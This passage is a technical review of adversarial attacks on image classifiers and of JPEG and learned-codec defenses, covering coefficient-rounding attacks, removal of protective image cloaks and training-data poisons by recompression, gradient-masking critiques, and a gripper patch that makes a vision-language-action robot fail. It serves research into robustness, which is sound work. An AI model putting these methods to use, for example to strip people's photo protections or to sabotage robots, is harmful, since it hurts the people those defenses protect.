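| I-FGSM with interpolation | 56.3% | 54.4% | 49.0% | 33.9% |

Interpolation raised the success rate by 16 points even without compression. At JPEG quality 50, the smoothed attack kept 87% of its uncompressed success rate and the ordinary attack kept 77%. At quality 25, they kept 60% and 57%, so smoothing added little resistance to strong compression. The smoothed attack's advantage at quality 25 came mostly from better transfer.

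For comparison, Guo, Zhou and colleagues ran Shin and Song's attack tuned to JPEG quality 25. It did well near that setting, but when they used IR152 to compute the perturbations, it succeeded less often than ordinary I-FGSM at qualities above 40. Interpolation avoids this dependence on one setting, but the published algorithm blurs real detail because it shrinks and enlarges the whole picture, including the face. Their success rates don't measure this blurring. The algorithm also lists no step that brings the pixels back within the perturbation budget afterwards.

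### Writing the JPEG coefficients directly

When an attacker computes pixel values and then saves them as a JPEG, the encoder rounds the DCT coefficients. In *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2021) instead use the gradient in the DCT domain to choose which way to round each coefficient. The result is already a JPEG file, so saving it can't destroy the perturbation.

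Suppose that coefficient (4,4) of a photograph is 13 and the file uses quality 75, where the step is 34. An ordinary encoder stores 0, an error of 13. If raising this coefficient would mislead the network, the attacker can store 1 instead, which the decoder turns into 34, an error of 21. Each pixel in the block then becomes 4.25 grey levels lighter or darker than under ordinary JPEG. The squared error from this coefficient rises from 169 to 441. If the coefficient had been 2, it would have risen from 4 to 1,024. Rounding the wrong way adds the least error when a coefficient lies nearly halfway between two multiples of the step.

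The attacker therefore has to weigh each coefficient's effect on the network against the distortion it causes. Shi and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Fast rounding scores each coefficient's importance to the attack and rounds only the most important ones adversarially. Iterative rounding adds a distortion penalty to the loss. They report that both methods produce effective adversarial JPEG files with low distortion.

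The method guarantees that the perturbation survives when the attacker saves the file, but not when a website compresses it again. If the site recompresses the file at quality 92 without resizing it, the new step is 11, so the coefficient of 34 becomes 33. At quality 60 the step is 54, so the coefficient rises to 54 and the pattern grows to ±6.75 grey levels. At quality 25 the step is 136, and the pattern disappears. If the site resizes the picture first, the old coefficients no longer line up with the new blocks. Facebook's usual setting would therefore do little harm to such a file, but a determined opponent could choose a coarser setting.

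Bonnet, Furon and Bas, in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, also produced adversarial images already quantized as JPEG. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, Sielmann (2023) compared perturbations in different coefficients and found that medium frequencies worked best, especially against JPEG defenses. This agrees with the face recognition results, where attacks using both low and medium frequencies were stronger than those using low frequencies alone.

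### Searching for the compressor's quality

An attacker who can send pictures to the target system can learn something about its compression from the outputs. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) used this in the C&W attack. They put a differentiable JPEG in front of the network, queried the target once for each picture and searched for the quality setting that best suited the attack. Shin and Song had instead computed a gradient for every quality setting on their list at every step.

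Soares de Souza and colleagues tested the parts of their attack separately, with full access to the network. The table gives the success rates at three quality settings and the average distortion.

| Attack | Average distortion | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.0665 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| C&W through JPEG at one fixed quality | 0.0684 | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% |
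| C&W with the search for a quality | 0.1210 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

With one fixed quality in the search, the attack worked well only at quality 80. Its success rate fell to about a fifth of the peak at quality 70 and about a sixth at quality 90. Searching for a quality made the attack almost equally successful at all three settings, but it didn't raise the peak success rate, and the average distortion was 77% greater than with a fixed quality.

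The method should need less computing than an ensemble, but Soares de Souza and colleagues left a direct comparison of running times to later work. It solves a somewhat easier problem than the one a person faces when posting a photograph, because the attacker can query a classifier that is already running, while the person posting can't query a compressor that someone will choose next year. That person can only optimize over a wide range of qualities, as Aneja and colleagues did when they trained their portrait protection on random qualities from 1 to 99. The perturbation must then be strong enough for the coarsest setting that matters, even if most viewers receive the picture at quality 92.

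### Cloaks and poisoned training images

An image cloak is a perturbation added by the picture's owner, and compression becomes a tool for anyone who wants to remove it. The owner has to act first and can't strengthen the cloak in every existing copy once the picture is online. Someone trying to remove the cloak can then examine the picture and try several operations. They don't need to know how the cloak works, as long as the processed picture is still good enough for their purpose.

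Some cloaks are meant to stop image generators from editing a photograph. PhotoGuard, for example, disturbs the compact internal description that a generator's encoder makes of the picture. Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) found in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* that protective perturbations of this kind are not robust to JPEG compression, so anyone who wants to edit a protected picture can first save it again as a JPEG.

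Owners can also poison pictures that others might collect as training data. The perturbations give the network an easy shortcut to the training labels, which it learns instead of the pictures' content, so it does badly on ordinary pictures. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, removed such shortcuts by compressing the poisoned pictures before training. This restored the accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 to an average of 81.73% across twelve poisoning methods, about 38 points more than with the best earlier preprocessing.

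No single operation worked best against all the poisons. JPEG removed high-frequency perturbations, while converting the images to greyscale was more effective against low-frequency ones. An owner who moves a perturbation to low frequencies so that it survives JPEG may therefore still lose it to another one-line operation, especially if much of the perturbation is in the colours.

The face cloaks that Zhang and colleagues tested lost far less to JPEG than these results might suggest. But the test allowed perturbations twice as large as the common limit of 8/255, and the cloaks only had to make the recognition system miss a match. Such a cloak can still work after compression has weakened it considerably. A training poison has to control what a network learns from thousands of pictures, and an editing cloak has to visibly spoil the generator's output, so neither result carries over to the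 other kind of cloak.

### MetaCloak-JPEG

*MetaCloak-JPEG*, from April 2026, tries to make a cloak survive the compression that social networks apply. It targets DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes an image generator on four to eight photographs of a person so that it can produce new pictures of them. The paper assumes that platforms use JPEG quality settings between 50 and 95.

PGD computes the cloak by raising the generator's denoising loss, which measures how badly the generator recovers a picture from a noisy version. It takes 200 steps of half a grey level within a budget of 8/255. At each step, it averages the gradients over four randomly processed copies of the picture. Most copies go through JPEG, with straight-through gradients for the rounding, and some are also blurred, flipped or cropped. The JPEG quality is drawn at random, and the lowest allowed value starts at 95 and falls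 to 50 because strong compression at the start made the gradients too noisy.

Several details of this procedure are inconsistent. According to the text, about 70% of copies go through JPEG, but the shares in the table add up to 85%. The formula lowers the minimum quality to 50 by step 100, yet the reported minimum at step 190 is 52, which fits a decline spread over the whole run. Before each PGD step, the method also briefly trains a copy of the generator on the protected pictures to imitate DreamBooth. The printed algorithm then restores the old weights before computing the perturbation, which would cancel this training, but according to the text the restoration comes afterwards.

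The paper's main claim is a "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3%. If δ is the difference between the protected and the original picture, and δ′ is the same difference after JPEG has compressed both, the rate is

$$\sqrt{\cos(\delta, \delta') \times \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta'\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)}$$

The cosine is 1 if the perturbation keeps its direction, and the second factor is the share of its length that remains. Taking the square root of their product makes the result look better, since a rate of 91.3% corresponds to a product of 0.83. A perturbation that kept its direction but lost 17% of its length would get the same rate. The paper doesn't give a quality setting for this figure. It compares the 91.3% with about 35% for an "unprotected baseline", but an unprotected picture has no perturbation to measure.

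A high survival rate means that the perturbation looks much the same after compression, but it doesn't show that the cloak still protects the person. To test protection, the paper compares denoising losses on only four portraits. The table gives the average losses at five of the nine quality settings tested. Higher losses should mean better protection.

| Quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
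|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 |
| 90 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.304 |
| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 |
| 60 | 0.156 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 |

MetaCloak-JPEG had the highest average loss at all nine JPEG qualities, and PhotoGuard had a lower average than the unprotected pictures at five of them. But each average comes from only eight random draws, with standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.18. The loss for the unprotected pictures also varies by a factor of two between qualities, with no clear trend. At quality 60, MetaCloak-JPEG's lead over PhotoGuard is 0.016, far too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's results table also still contains an instruction to fill in the exact numbers.

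The measure also favours MetaCloak-JPEG, whose search directly maximizes the denoising loss, while PhotoGuard attacks the encoder instead. A more informative comparison would use the original MetaCloak, with and without straight-through JPEG, and then train DreamBooth on the compressed pictures to see whether it could still reproduce the person. The paper lists these tests as future work, with the caveat that nobody has yet validated the denoising loss as a predictor of DreamBooth's failure.

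*MetaCloak-JPEG* also claims, incorrectly, to be the first work to make perturbations robust to JPEG by sending gradients through a differentiable version of it. Shin and Song did this more than eight years earlier, in 2017, and BPDA applied straight-through gradients to JPEG in 2018. Aneja and colleagues had also used the approach to protect portraits, in TAFIM in 2021. *MetaCloak-JPEG* cites none of these three works. It cites the differentiable JPEG of Reich and colleagues but describes it as research on image quality, although they also used it to attack classifiers. The combination of straight-through JPEG with MetaCloak's imitation of DreamBooth training may be new.

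## Learned codecs and JPEG under adaptive attack, 2019 to 2026

JPEG uses the same wave patterns for every picture and takes its quantization steps from a fixed table. A learned codec replaces both with neural networks. An encoder network turns the picture into an array of numbers, the codec rounds them, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from the rounded numbers. Both networks learn from photographs which details to keep. Defenders hoped that such a codec would discard perturbations without the block edges and blur that make classifiers less accurate after strong JPEG compression.

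### Compression by neural networks

*ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019, introduced a codec built specifically as a defense. Its nine-layer encoder stores 12 bits for each pixel instead of the usual 24, and a second nine-layer network rebuilds the picture. Reducing each colour value to 4 bits also leaves 12 bits per pixel, but it treats every value separately, whereas the encoder can use what neighbouring pixels have in common.

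The codec learned from the 50,000 clean training pictures of CIFAR-10, without any adversarial examples. Training minimized

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum \lVert \mathrm{Rec}(\mathrm{Com}(x)+\varphi)-x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert \mathrm{Com}(x)\rVert^2$$

where Com is the encoder, Rec is the decoder and φ is random noise. The first term is small when the rebuilt picture is close to the original, and the second when the code contains many zeros. The noise prepares the encoder for the rounding. Its outputs lie between 0 and 1, so without noise it could store detail in small differences, such as 0.61 instead of 0.64. The codec would lose that detail when it turned each output into a single bit. Noise makes small differences unreliable during training, so the encoder learns to produce values near 0 or 1.

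Jia and colleagues reported better results than earlier defenses against FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. Mahmood and colleagues pointed out that Jia's group had tested no black-box attacks, and that earlier defenses using similar networks had done poorly. The cutoff that produces the bits also has zero gradient almost everywhere, so a gradient attack through the real codec would fail for the same reason as one through real JPEG.

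In April 2025, Räber, Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zürich compared JPEG with two newer codecs, ELIC and HiFiC, in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. ELIC is trained to reconstruct pictures accurately, and HiFiC is also trained to make them look natural. They tested the codecs on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished labels, using a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The table shows accuracy after ten steps of I-FGSM. "Unaware" means that the attacker ignored the codec, and "aware" means that the attacker computed gradients through it.

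| Network and codec | Clean | 4/255, unaware | 4/255, aware | 12/255, unaware | 12/255, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 100% | 6% | – | 2% | – |
| ResNet-50, JPEG at quality 25 | 100% | 99% | 28% | 97% | 17% |
| ResNet-50, ELIC | 98% | 98% | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| ResNet-50, HiFiC | 98% | 97% | 38% | 96% | 12% |
| ViT, none | 100% | 4% | – | 0% | – |
| ViT, JPEG at quality 25 | 100% | 90% | 11% | 26% | 2% |
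| ViT, ELIC | 99% | 98% | 50% | 95% | 9% |
| ViT, HiFiC | 100% | 99% | 26% | 97% | 4% |

The learned codecs' clearest advantage was on the ViT against an unaware attacker. At 12/255, HiFiC kept 97% accuracy and JPEG kept 26%. However, the learned codecs also compressed more heavily. On ImageNet pictures, JPEG at quality 25 used 0.78 bits per pixel, while ELIC used 0.14 and HiFiC 0.15. The learned codecs may have removed more of the perturbation because they discarded more of the image overall. Still, they did little harm to clean accuracy, while JPEG at quality 5, which used 0.35 bits per pixel, greatly lowered the ViT's clean accuracy.

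According to the abstract, the learned codecs show "substantial effectiveness" even against white-box attacks. ELIC's 54% and 50% at 4/255 fit that description, but at 12/255 no codec kept more than 18%. The attack also ran for only ten steps, which is a short search.

### Stronger attacks on the same kind of defense

Later in 2025, the same four researchers re-examined these results. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, moved to the full ImageNet task with its 1,000 labels and added attacks tailored to compression defenses. They used PGD in five ways against every codec, with some exceptions for one that they tested less fully:

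- An unaware attacker runs PGD on the classifier alone.
- A white-box attacker sends gradients through the codec. For JPEG, this requires a differentiable copy like Shin and Song's.
- Straight-through BPDA uses the real codec forward and the identity backward.
- U-Net BPDA also uses the real codec forward, but takes its gradients from a U-Net, a network that the attacker has trained to imitate the codec.
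- The distortion attack makes the codec reproduce the picture as badly as possible, in the hope that the damage will confuse the classifier.

The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The Hyperprior codec and ELIC are designed to reconstruct images accurately. CRDR has an adjustable setting for how natural its images look, and the table includes results for the lowest and highest values.

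| Codec | Clean | Unaware | White-box | Straight-through | U-Net | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% | 68.67% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% | 78.82% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% | 54.48% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% | 59.20% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% | 41.28% |
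| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% | 55.67% |

When the attacker was unaware of the defense, accuracy with JPEG fell by less than five percentage points. When the attacker took gradients through a copy of JPEG, accuracy fell to 8.72%. The U-Net attack lowered it further, to 5.19%, but Räber and colleagues list 100 steps for that attack and 10 for the white-box and straight-through attacks, so the extra steps may account for the difference. When they ran the white-box attack for 400 steps on a sample of 5,000 images, only 13 were still classified correctly (0.26%).

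The distortion attack was weak against every codec. A badly reproduced picture can still be recognizable, and the search is not guided by which errors would change the label.

### How the Hyperprior codec hid its weakness

Hyperprior's results point to gradient masking. Its accuracy under the white-box attack was 78.84%, the highest in the table and slightly higher than on clean images, but it fell to 48.76% under an attack that ignored the codec.

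Räber and colleagues confirmed that the gradient through Hyperprior was about as useful to the attacker as noise. When they replaced it with a random vector, accuracy after 400 steps at 4/255 was 79.22%, compared with 78.92% for the real gradient.

Räber and colleagues trained the U-Net for 20 epochs to reproduce the codec's output on inputs with and without added noise. Its smooth layers provided the useful gradients that the codec lacked, and the attack still checked every candidate with the real codec. Accuracy fell to 0.98% at 4/255 and 0.02% at 8/255. The longer search can't explain the drop, since 400 steps with the codec's own gradient achieved nothing.

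Straight-through BPDA, which treats the codec as the identity function when computing gradients, also worked well, leaving 10.94% accuracy. The identity was a reasonable approximation of Hyperprior, which changed the images so little that ResNet-50's clean accuracy was within two percentage points of the 80.64% it reached without a codec. It was a worse approximation of codecs that rebuilt more of the image, such as HiFiC and CRDR.

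### Realism and whether it makes a classifier robust

Räber and colleagues attribute the better results of HiFiC and CRDR to realism. A codec's distortion measures how far each rebuilt picture x̂ is from its original x. Realism instead compares the whole collection of rebuilt pictures with the whole collection of natural ones:

$$D=\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(x,\hat{x})], \qquad R=-d(p_{\hat{X}},p_X)$$

Here Δ is a distance between two pictures, such as the Euclidean distance, and d measures how much two probability distributions differ. Realism reaches its maximum of zero when the rebuilt pictures, as a group, are indistinguishable from real photographs.

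If compression removes the texture of a tree's leaves, a codec with low distortion tends to return a smooth green area, which is a safe average of the textures that might have been there. A realistic codec fills in plausible leaves, although they differ from the real ones. Training can balance the two aims by minimizing

$$L=L_{\text{rate}}+\lambda D-\beta R$$

where the first term is the estimated number of bits, and λ and β set the weight of distortion and realism. CRDR and a similar codec, MRIC, let the user change β without training a new network.

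*Keep It Real* gives two reasons why realism might help: realistic pictures resemble those the classifier was trained on, and invented details may hide what remains of the perturbation. CRDR allows a fairly direct test because the same network can produce both realistic and less realistic pictures. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with CRDR under the white-box attack as the search gets longer.

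| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

High realism did better than low realism in every comparison. Some of that lead is unrelated to attacks, because the realistic images were also easier to classify when clean. But a difference remains after adjusting for clean accuracy. Under a 400-step attack at 4/255, the classifier kept 31% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism.

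The measured benefit depends heavily on how many steps the attack runs. The paper's main comparison uses ten steps of PGD for CRDR, and at 4/255 nearly half of the accuracy measured at ten steps was gone by 400. Most of the drop came in the first 100 steps, so running the same attack past 400 would probably lower accuracy little more, though a different attack might lower it substantially.

An attacker who knows the defender's β can still compute gradients with another value, and one of the paper's experiments tested this. Against CRDR at its highest realism, β = 5.12, gradients computed at that setting left 24.32% accuracy at 8/255, while gradients computed at β = 0.64 left 21.18%. Against CRDR at its lowest realism, the defender's own setting gave the strongest attack. High realism therefore seems to mask some of the gradient, although the abstract attributes its advantage to something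 other than gradient masking.

Räber and colleagues support the abstract's claim by measuring how unevenly the loss varies around attacked images. The standard deviation was 0.33 with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, so higher realism did not make the loss more uneven. But it was only 0.05 for the classifier without a codec, and they acknowledge in the appendix that CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking". The measured 19.22% is therefore an upper limit on CRDR's robust accuracy at that budget.

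Realism does not appear to remove perturbations in general, since it did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven of the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks listed by RobustBench, a public ranking. All eleven became less accurate, both on clean pictures and at every attack budget. At 4/255, they lost between 3.9 and 6.0 points.

They suggest that the codec may discard details the robust networks rely on, or that training has fitted these networks too closely to the exact noise that PGD produces. Whatever the cause, a defender who can use one of these networks has no reason to add CRDR. Without CRDR, the robust networks kept 58% to 71% accuracy at 4/255, about three times as much as the ordinary ResNet-50 kept with CRDR after 400 steps. However, many of the robust networks are larger, and the two tests weren't matched.

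The paper also compares CRDR with two defenses that use diffusion models to clean images. Against ten steps of PGD at 4/255, the diffusion defenses kept 38.71% and 42.15% accuracy, and CRDR kept 35.88%. CRDR processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while the more accurate diffusion defense took more than an hour. The comparison covers only short attacks, and CRDR did not keep this accuracy under longer ones.

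### Compressing a picture many times

Some defenders compress and rebuild each picture several times. Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues did this in *(Compress and Restore)ᴺ* in 2023. Räber and colleagues reported in their April paper that repetition made compression a much better defense, even when the attacker computed gradients through every round. Five rounds raised the time per picture from 14 milliseconds to between 33 and 36, which is still fast enough for many uses.

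*Keep It Real* traced most of this gain to gradient masking. A defense with 50 rounds of JPEG kept 67.92% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 when the attacker sent gradients through all 50 rounds. Accuracy fell to 43.56% when the attacker used only five rounds to compute the attack, and to 7.10% when the attacker used one. A defense with one round kept 5.50% against the same single-round attack, so the other 49 rounds added only 1.6 percentage points.

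The rounding explains why an attacker should copy less of the defense. Further rounds of JPEG at the same quality barely change the image, but they can still shrink the gradient. With Shin and Song's cubic approximation of rounding, a coefficient at 0.235 of a quantization step has a slope of 0.166 in the first round and becomes 0.013. In the second round, its slope is 3 × 0.013², or about 0.0005. The chain rule multiplies the two slopes, so the gradient for this coefficient is roughly 2,000 times smaller with two rounds than with one.

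### JPEG and bit-depth reduction as quick checks

Researchers who design new attacks still test them against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, because these defenses are easy to add and an attack that fails against them has an obvious weakness.

Tae and Lee's *DRIFT* (2026) is an attack on robots, unrelated to the 2025 paper of the same name that tested the Barrage of Random Transforms. It targets vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One target, π₀, uses the vision-language model PaliGemma to process its images and instructions. The attacker places a small patch on the robot's gripper, where it covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image. The attacker can set the patch's pixels to any value, rather than being limited to small changes.

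In simulation, the patch made π₀ fail an average of 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, across four task groups. The robot typically closed its gripper within the first few movements, long before reaching the object.

Strong JPEG compression prevented most of these failures. At quality 75 and above, the patch still broke 75% to 100% of tasks in two of the four task groups. Below a quality of about 50 to 60, it broke 0% to 12% of tasks in three groups. In the fourth, which contains longer tasks, it still broke 16% to 21% even at quality 10. Part of that may be because the patch covers something the robot needs to see, since a patch of random pixels broke 8.8% of the longer tasks without compression. JPEG did limited harm to normal operation, as the robot completed 71% to 100% of tasks without a patch at all tested qualities.

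Tae and Lee then included JPEG in the search for a patch. At quality 50, the attack's success rose from 2% to 28.7%. They describe JPEG as a simple way to reduce the risk and don't claim that it protects completely. But they report only one adaptive result, and they don't break it down by task or explain how they obtained gradients through the rounding. A patch with no limit on its pixel values could contain broad, high-contrast patterns that quality 50 would preserve, so a better search might recover much more of the original success rate.

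*Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a recent comparison for small perturbations of whole pictures. It introduces JAD, a black-box attack that trains an image generator on adversarial examples for two known networks and then uses the generator against a network that the attacker can only query. The attacks were static, because Li, Wang and colleagues made adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures for a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and only then passed them through several defenses. The table gives the success rates for JAD and four other black-box attacks.

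| Attack | No defense | JPEG | Bit-depth reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 93.23% | 41.12% | 23.17% |
| ADBA | 98.74% | 23.69% | 21.38% |
| MCG-Attack | 95.95% | 32.70% | 32.70% |
| CDMA | 99.68% | 61.36% | 82.50% |
| JAD | 99.79% | 65.40% | 78.10% or 45.15% |

For bit-depth reduction, the paper gives JAD's success as 78.10% in its table but 45.15% in its text. Either figure would put JAD second to CDMA.

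Li and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as the network gave a wrong label, so many of the resulting images were probably close to a boundary between labels. That makes their perturbations easy to undo, as with the low-confidence C&W images in the earlier tests. Yet about two thirds of JAD's images still fooled the network after JPEG compression, although the search did not account for it. JPEG and bit-depth reduction can therefore expose fragile perturbations, but getting past them in such a test shows only that an attack can beat two weak defenses.

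### Attacks that come after compression

All these tests place JPEG between the attacker and the classifier. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) reverse the order in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. Their attacker receives a picture that a website or device has already compressed, alters its decoded pixels and passes it to the classifier. For an original image x, compression T and classifier g, the output is g(T(x + δ)) in the earlier tests and g(T(x) + η) in theirs, where δ and η are the perturbations added before and after compression.

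If the image is compressed before the attacker perturbs it, JPEG can't remove any of the perturbation. The attacker can use an ordinary attack on the classifier, without gradients through JPEG. Evans and colleagues argue that compression also makes the attack easier, because the lost detail reduces the classifier's margin for the correct label and the image starts closer to a decision boundary.

On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels, their ResNet-18 labelled 79.26% of the clean pictures correctly. FGSM reduced this to 23.38%, and compressing the attacked pictures with JPEG raised it to 45.86%. When FGSM was applied after JPEG instead, accuracy was only 8.46%.

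The two orders may not have had the same budget. Evans and colleagues state that the two budgets are identical, but their default settings give FGSM an ε of 0.01 without compression and 0.02 after it. In their comparison of budgets, shown below, 8.46% is the result for a budget of 0.06, while FGSM's 23.38% is closest to the result for 0.04.

| ε | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
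| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% | 28.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At equal attack budgets, compressing images first lowers accuracy under FGSM by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The difference shrinks as the budget grows, although the paper describes it as growing. Another of its tables shows the opposite effect for PGD on the same network, where accuracy is 0.01% on ordinary images and 4.73% on compressed ones.

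A gap of a few points could also come from compression alone. On ImageNet, JPEG at quality 25 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.10% to 66.29% before any attack. To show that compression amplifies an attack, the experiment would need to compare how much the same attack lowers accuracy with and without compression.

The evidence for the proposed cause has a similar problem. Evans and colleagues altered 100 correctly classified images in many small steps and found that fewer of the altered copies kept the correct label when compression was stronger. But they compressed each copy after altering it, and they say compression helps in that order. They also used a bound on how fast the classifier's output can change to derive an upper limit on the size of perturbation it can withstand. Such a bound supports the opposite conclusion, that perturbations below a certain size can't change the label.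 The bound also doesn't apply to JPEG, because JPEG's output jumps at every rounding boundary.

The paper's threat model is still useful, even if the amplification is small. If a service compresses pictures only when users upload them, JPEG gives no protection against someone who can alter the decoded copy before it reaches the classifier. The service would have to compress the picture again immediately before classification, and an attacker who expects this can include the second compression in the search.
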